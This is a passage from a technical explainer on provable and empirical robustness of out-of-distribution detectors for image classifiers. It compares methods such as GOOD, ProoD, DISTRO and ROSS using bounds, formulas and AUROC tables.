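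A gap of 3 corresponds to a confidence of 0.953, so no input in the ball can exceed that. The true maximum is lower, because a gap of 3 would require h_1 to be 0.2 and h_2 to be 0, but h_1 is 0.2 only at (0.6, 0.4), where h_2 is 0.1. The largest gap in either direction is 2, which gives a confidence of 0.881. IBP's bound is too high because it treats the hidden units as if they could vary independently.

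In a deep network, the looseness of IBP's bounds accumulates from layer to layer. Some convolutional layers of the CIFAR-10 network that Bitterwolf and colleagues used have units with 1,152 inputs. If the weights of such a unit average 0.03 in absolute value, its interval is about 35 times as wide as those of its inputs. Three such layers would widen the intervals by a factor of about 41,000, ignoring any narrowing by ReLU. IBP therefore gives useful bounds mainly for networks whose training has kept the intervals narrow.

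### From intervals to a training loss

The softmax probability of class k can be written as 1 / Σ_l exp(−(f_k − f_l)), so a bound on the differences between logits gives a bound on confidence. Let D_kl be the upper limit of f_k − f_l in the ball, with D_kk = 0. Then

confidence in the ball ≤ max over k of 1 / Σ_l exp(−D_kl)

Bitterwolf and colleagues compute D_kl by subtracting the last-layer weights of class l from those of class k and applying the interval rule to the result. Bounding the two logits separately would be looser, because the same hidden unit could then take different values in each. With ten classes, a limit of 0.97 on every difference between two logits gives a confidence bound of 0.227, as for the chimpanzee. A limit of 5 gives a bound of 0.943.

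This bound is hard to train on directly because the differences are enormous at first, which causes numerical problems. The group simplified it by using only D*, the largest of all the D_kl. Each of the K terms in the sum is at least exp(−D*), so the logarithm of the confidence is at most D* − log K. But D* can still be thousands of times larger than the classification loss, so they took a logarithm:

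L_CUB(z; ε) = log(D*²/2 + 1)

For D* = 1,000 the loss is only 13.1, and doubling D* adds 1.4. For small D*, the loss is close to D*²/2 and flattens smoothly at zero. The training objective is the usual classification loss plus a weight times the average of L_CUB over the outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues call the method GOOD, for Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection. It is unrelated to the 2025 method of the same name that generates outliers with a diffusion model.

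GOOD needs no inner search, and each bound takes about as much computation as a few forward passes. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, training started from a trained CEDA classifier and ran for another 900 epochs, with the radius increasing over about the first 200.

### Leaving the hardest outliers out of the proof

Some outlier photographs show objects from the classifier's own classes, so the quantile version of GOOD trains for provably low confidence only around the easier outliers. It sorts the outliers in each batch by L_CUB(z; ε) and uses that loss for the easier ones. For the harder ones it uses L_CUB(z; 0), which penalises high confidence only at the photograph itself. GOOD80 uses L_CUB(z; ε) for the easiest 80%, or 102 of the 128 outliers in a batch, and GOOD100 uses it for all of them.

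The choice of quantile had a large effect on CIFAR-10. The table uses CIFAR-100 photographs as OOD inputs and a radius of 0.01. The last column gives the average proven bound on confidence around these photographs:

| Training | AUROC | Worst-case AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC | Mean confidence on CIFAR-10 | Mean bound on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACET | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 | 71.8% | 100.0% |
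| GOOD20 | 0.903 | 0.324 | 0.118 | 78.9% | 91.4% |
| GOOD60 | 0.886 | 0.426 | 0.349 | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| GOOD80 | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 | 64.1% | 64.4% |
| GOOD100 | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 | 49.6% | 46.0% |

Larger quantiles give stronger guarantees but worse detection of unaltered photographs. GOOD100 detects them less well than plain training does (0.843). Bitterwolf and colleagues prefer GOOD80 as a compromise, and it matches the 90.1% accuracy of plain training with the same network.

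GOOD80's guarantee is still weak in absolute terms. The upper bound on its confidence around a CIFAR-100 photograph averages 64.4%, slightly above its average confidence of 64.1% on CIFAR-10 images. An attacker who could reach all the bounds would push the AUROC to 0.423, below chance. But even that worst case is better than OE's result, since OE's AUROC fell to 0.110 under an actual attack.

GOOD80's true worst-case AUROC is between 0.423 and 0.482, and ACET's is between 0 and 0.745, so these ranges don't settle which is better. If the attack on ACET came close to the true maximum confidence in the ball, ACET is much better.

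On SVHN the guarantees are nearly as good as the results under attack. GOOD100's bound on confidence averages 16.7% around CIFAR-100 photographs, which places its AUROC between 0.973 and 0.977, and its accuracy of 96.3% is slightly above ACET's 96.0%. On MNIST the guarantee is almost useless for handwritten letters. GOOD100's mean confidence on unaltered letters is only 27.1%, against 75.0% for ACET, but its bound over the balls of radius 0.3 around them averages 99.2%.

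### Unproven does not mean broken

The average proven upper bound on ACET's confidence was 100% for all twelve combinations of training set and outlier test set, including uniform noise. Plain, CEDA and OE classifiers had the same bound. For OE on photographs, the attacks found inputs with very high confidence. For ACET they mostly found no such inputs, so its high bound is due to wide intervals.

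A tighter method of proof can guarantee more about ACET classifiers. Meinke and colleagues mention other researchers who obtained some guarantees with a more elaborate verification technique, although training with IBP gives significantly better ones. ACET trains a network to have no confident input that PGD can reach, which doesn't necessarily make the network easy to analyse, because its confidence can be low throughout a ball even when its intervals are wide.

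### Guarantees that also hold far from the data

Neither ACET nor GOOD has a proof covering inputs far from all the data, where Theorem 3.1 predicts near-certainty for ordinary ReLU networks. Meinke and Hein's method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), solves this problem by changing the classifier to output the blended probabilities from their formula described earlier. A network supplies the class probabilities q_k, and two Gaussian mixtures (sums of bell-shaped densities) supply p_in and p_out.

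If the ratio p_in/p_out is at most b throughout some region, then with λ = 1

confidence ≤ (1 + K·b) / (K·(1 + b))

This approaches 1/K as b goes to 0. For example, in one dimension, let p_in and p_out be bell curves centred at 0 with standard deviations 1 and 2. At x = 4 the ratio p_in/p_out is 0.005, and with ten classes the confidence can't exceed 0.104. Further out, the ratio keeps falling, so the confidence approaches 0.1 whatever the network's logits are.

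Near the data, Gaussian mixtures are too crude to tell one kind of photograph from another. The guarantees also hold in ellipsoids whose shape depends on the training data. Bitterwolf and colleagues computed bounds for ellipsoids large enough to contain an l-infinity ball, but these were useless even around uniform noise. Attacks confirmed that CCU gives little protection near photographs. On CIFAR-10, its worst-case AUROC was 0.233 against CIFAR-100 and 0.148 against SVHN, far below ACET's.

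### ProoD: a small network that carries the proof

ProoD, the method that Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein proposed after breaking the earlier defences, replaces the two mixtures with a discriminator. This is a small network that estimates the probability s(x) that an input is in-distribution. The joint classifier is

p_k(x) = s(x) · q_k(x) + (1 − s(x))/K

Since q_k can't exceed 1, the confidence in a ball is at most 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · s_max, where s_max is the upper bound on s in that ball. With ten classes, s_max = 0.1 gives a bound of 0.19. Only the discriminator has to be bounded, so the classifier that supplies q_k can be any deep network. GOOD has to bound the differences between all pairs of classes, whereas ProoD needs one bound on a five-layer network.

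The discriminator is trained first. It learns to separate genuine images from outliers, using the IBP bound around each outlier and the unaltered image for each genuine example. The discriminator is then kept fixed while the classifier trains on the joint formula with the loss from Outlier Exposure. The classifier is already uncertain on unaltered outliers, but it may become confident on attacked ones, and the discriminator then limits the joint confidence.

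The discriminator also removes the overconfidence far from the data. Its last layer computes

g = b − Σ_j a_j h_j, with every a_j > 0

where the h_j are the outputs of ReLU units, and s = 1/(1 + exp(−g)). Far enough along a ray from the origin, the network is affine, so every h_j is a straight line in the scaling factor α. No h_j can slope downwards for ever, since ReLU outputs are never negative. If at least one slopes upwards, g goes to −∞, s goes to 0 and every class probability goes to 1/K. The condition that one of them slopes upwards is an assumption of the theorem. Meinke and colleagues searched for directions that would keep s high, and it fell to 0 in all 100 directions they found.

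The discriminator is trained as if attacked outliers and genuine images were equally common, so s tends to be low even for genuine images. Meinke and colleagues correct for this by adding a constant Δ to g before they train the classifier. Setting Δ = 3 multiplies the estimated odds that an input is genuine by 20, but it also raises the confidence bounds around outliers. If g is at most −2 around an outlier, the bound is 0.21 without the shift and 0.76 with it.

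These are the AUROCs for ProoD at a radius of 0.01:

| Trained on | Accuracy | OOD images | Unaltered | Worst case | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | CIFAR-100 | 0.898 | 0.468 | 0.461 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | SVHN | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | CIFAR-10 | 0.766 | 0.174 | 0.173 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | SVHN | 0.915 | 0.198 | 0.197 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 97.3% | Flowers | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
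| Restricted ImageNet | 97.3% | Aircraft | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.674 |

ProoD's accuracy and ordinary detection are about as good as OE's. In the main results of Meinke and colleagues, its guaranteed figures are within 0.014 of the worst-case figures found by the attacks, so the attacks on ProoD were close to the strongest possible. The same attacks may be further from the strongest possible on ACET, whose flat regions are harder to search.

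The proofs still offer very little to a user with a fixed confidence threshold. If the threshold accepts 95% of genuine CIFAR-10 images, ProoD guarantees only that the false positive rate is at most 99.9% on CIFAR-100 and 100% on the other three test sets. Meinke and colleagues write that no current method can give useful bounds on this rate.

The discriminator took about 16 hours to train for CIFAR on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and the classifier another 4 hours and 20 minutes. This is close to the 17 hours that Chen and colleagues estimated for ACET on the same type of card, though with a different network. A shorter schedule for the discriminator would have worked nearly as well. For Restricted ImageNet, the discriminator took 44 hours, and the classifier 15 hours on four larger cards. Meinke and colleagues considered that ACET required too much computation at this image size, although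 Augustin and colleagues had run it with a search of only 10 steps.

### Adding a denoiser

ProoD's classifier has no protection against attacks on genuine images, and its discriminator takes over only when the classifier fails. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) proposed DISTRO, which places a diffusion model in front of the classifier. DISTRO adds random Gaussian noise to the image, removes it with a single denoising step and classifies the result. The noise should mask the attacker's changes. DISTRO keeps ProoD's discriminator, which still receives the original image.

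They compared several released CIFAR-10 classifiers in one set of tests. The AUROCs are averages over a number of OOD datasets, with l-infinity attacks and bounds at a radius of 0.01:

| Method | Accuracy | Unaltered | Worst case | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 95.5% | 0.988 | 0.379 | 0 |
| ACET | 91.5% | 0.972 | 0.930 | 0 |
| ATOM | 92.3% | 0.988 | 0.447 | 0 |
| GOOD80 | 90.1% | 0.931 | 0.781 | 0.575 |
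| ProoD | 95.5% | 0.987 | 0.642 | 0.596 |
| DISTRO | 95.5% | 0.987 | 0.832 | 0.595 |

The ACET classifier is the one from Chen and colleagues that survived the earlier attacks. It again has the best worst-case AUROC on CIFAR-10, but loses four points of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, ACET's worst-case AUROC is only 0.277, compared with 0.438 for ProoD and 0.628 for DISTRO.

DISTRO improves on ProoD only in the AUROC measured under attack. The guaranteed AUROC stays the same because the proof depends entirely on the discriminator. DISTRO's true worst-case AUROC therefore lies between 0.595 and 0.832, a much wider range than ProoD's. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that diffusion adds randomness to the gradients and makes standard attacks much less effective, so some of the improvement may be another form of gradient masking.

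DISTRO helps against attacks on labelled images, a weak point of every detector that trains only around outliers. At a radius of 2/255, it classified 73.3% of the attacked CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 2.7% for ProoD and 69.0% for ACET. At 8/255, DISTRO classified 27.1% correctly, ProoD 0.0% and ACET 6.0%.

### What random smoothing can prove

Franco and colleagues also derived a guarantee that needs no special training. Let G(x) be the average prediction of a classifier over copies of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Averaging makes G change slowly with x. If its top class has a probability p above one half, then

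highest probability in G(x + δ) ≤ p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p), for every δ of l2 length below σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 0.6 and σ = 0.12, the bound is 0.80 and the radius 0.03. For p = 0.7 the formula gives 1.12, which is no restriction on a probability. Above about 0.66, the bound is always vacuous.

The condition that p exceeds one half is a larger problem for outliers, because a good detector should give them much lower confidence, and the theorem then gives no bound. Franco and colleagues assigned a score of 0 to every input they could not certify. An outlier with an average confidence of 0.49 therefore counts as perfectly recognised, although there may be a confident input nearby. This helps explain how ATOM reached a "guaranteed" l2 AUROC of 0.972 on CIFAR-10 when small l-infinity attacks reduced its AUROC to 0.447. The two figures use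 different balls, but the guaranteed AUROC does not prove that confidence stays low around outliers.

The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier. Nobody can compute its average exactly, so the group estimated it from 10,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. A certified prediction therefore takes thousands of times as much computation as an ordinary one.

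### Detectors added after training

Many OOD detectors need no training of their own and simply compute a score from a finished classifier. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, tested how well such detectors withstand attacks and proposed a more robust one, ROSS. It works with any existing score that is higher for genuine images:

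1. Make 25 copies of the image, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1.
2. Compute the existing score on every copy and take the median, S.
3. Compute the median distance of the 25 scores from S, which measures how unstable the score is.
4. If S is below a threshold that 95% of genuine validation images exceed, return S.
5. Otherwise, multiply the part of S above the threshold by 1 + 0.05/instability and add it to the threshold.

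With a threshold of 0.6 and a median of 0.9, an image gets a final score of 1.2 if its instability is 0.05, and 0.975 if its instability is 0.2. The idea is that noise changes the score less for genuine images than for outliers. The threshold prevents images with a steady but low score from benefiting from their stability.

The table gives AUROCs for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD datasets. PRO is a detector that looks for small changes that lower the score, and fDBD is a score that estimates the distance to the nearest boundary between classes:

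| Detector | Outlier attack, 2/255 | Outlier attack, 8/255 | Inlier attack, 2/255 | Inlier attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.578 | 0.038 | 0.684 | 0.279 |
| Temperature method of Liang and colleagues | 0.526 | 0.056 | 0.691 | 0.248 |
| PRO with fDBD | 0.749 | 0.196 | 0.827 | 0.541 |
| ROSS with softmax confidence | 0.777 | 0.527 | 0.777 | 0.523 |
| ROSS with fDBD | 0.810 | 0.588 | 0.810 | 0.591 |

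PRO is much more robust to inlier attacks than to outlier attacks, because it accounts for changes in only one direction. ROSS does about equally well against both. On CIFAR-100, ROSS's best AUROC under the outlier attack at 8/255 was 0.447, compared with 0.057 for softmax confidence.

ROSS gives no guarantee, and these attacks are probably not the strongest possible. They took 40 steps along the gradient of the existing score. An attacker who knew about ROSS could average the gradient over many noisy copies and target the final score. Stoica and colleagues describe ROSS as a light first line of defence and expect adversarial training to stay useful against stronger attacks. Even under the attacks in the table, ROSS with fDBD accepts 82% of the outliers at 8/255 when its threshold accepts 95% of genuine images. Each prediction also takes 25 passes through the network instead of one.
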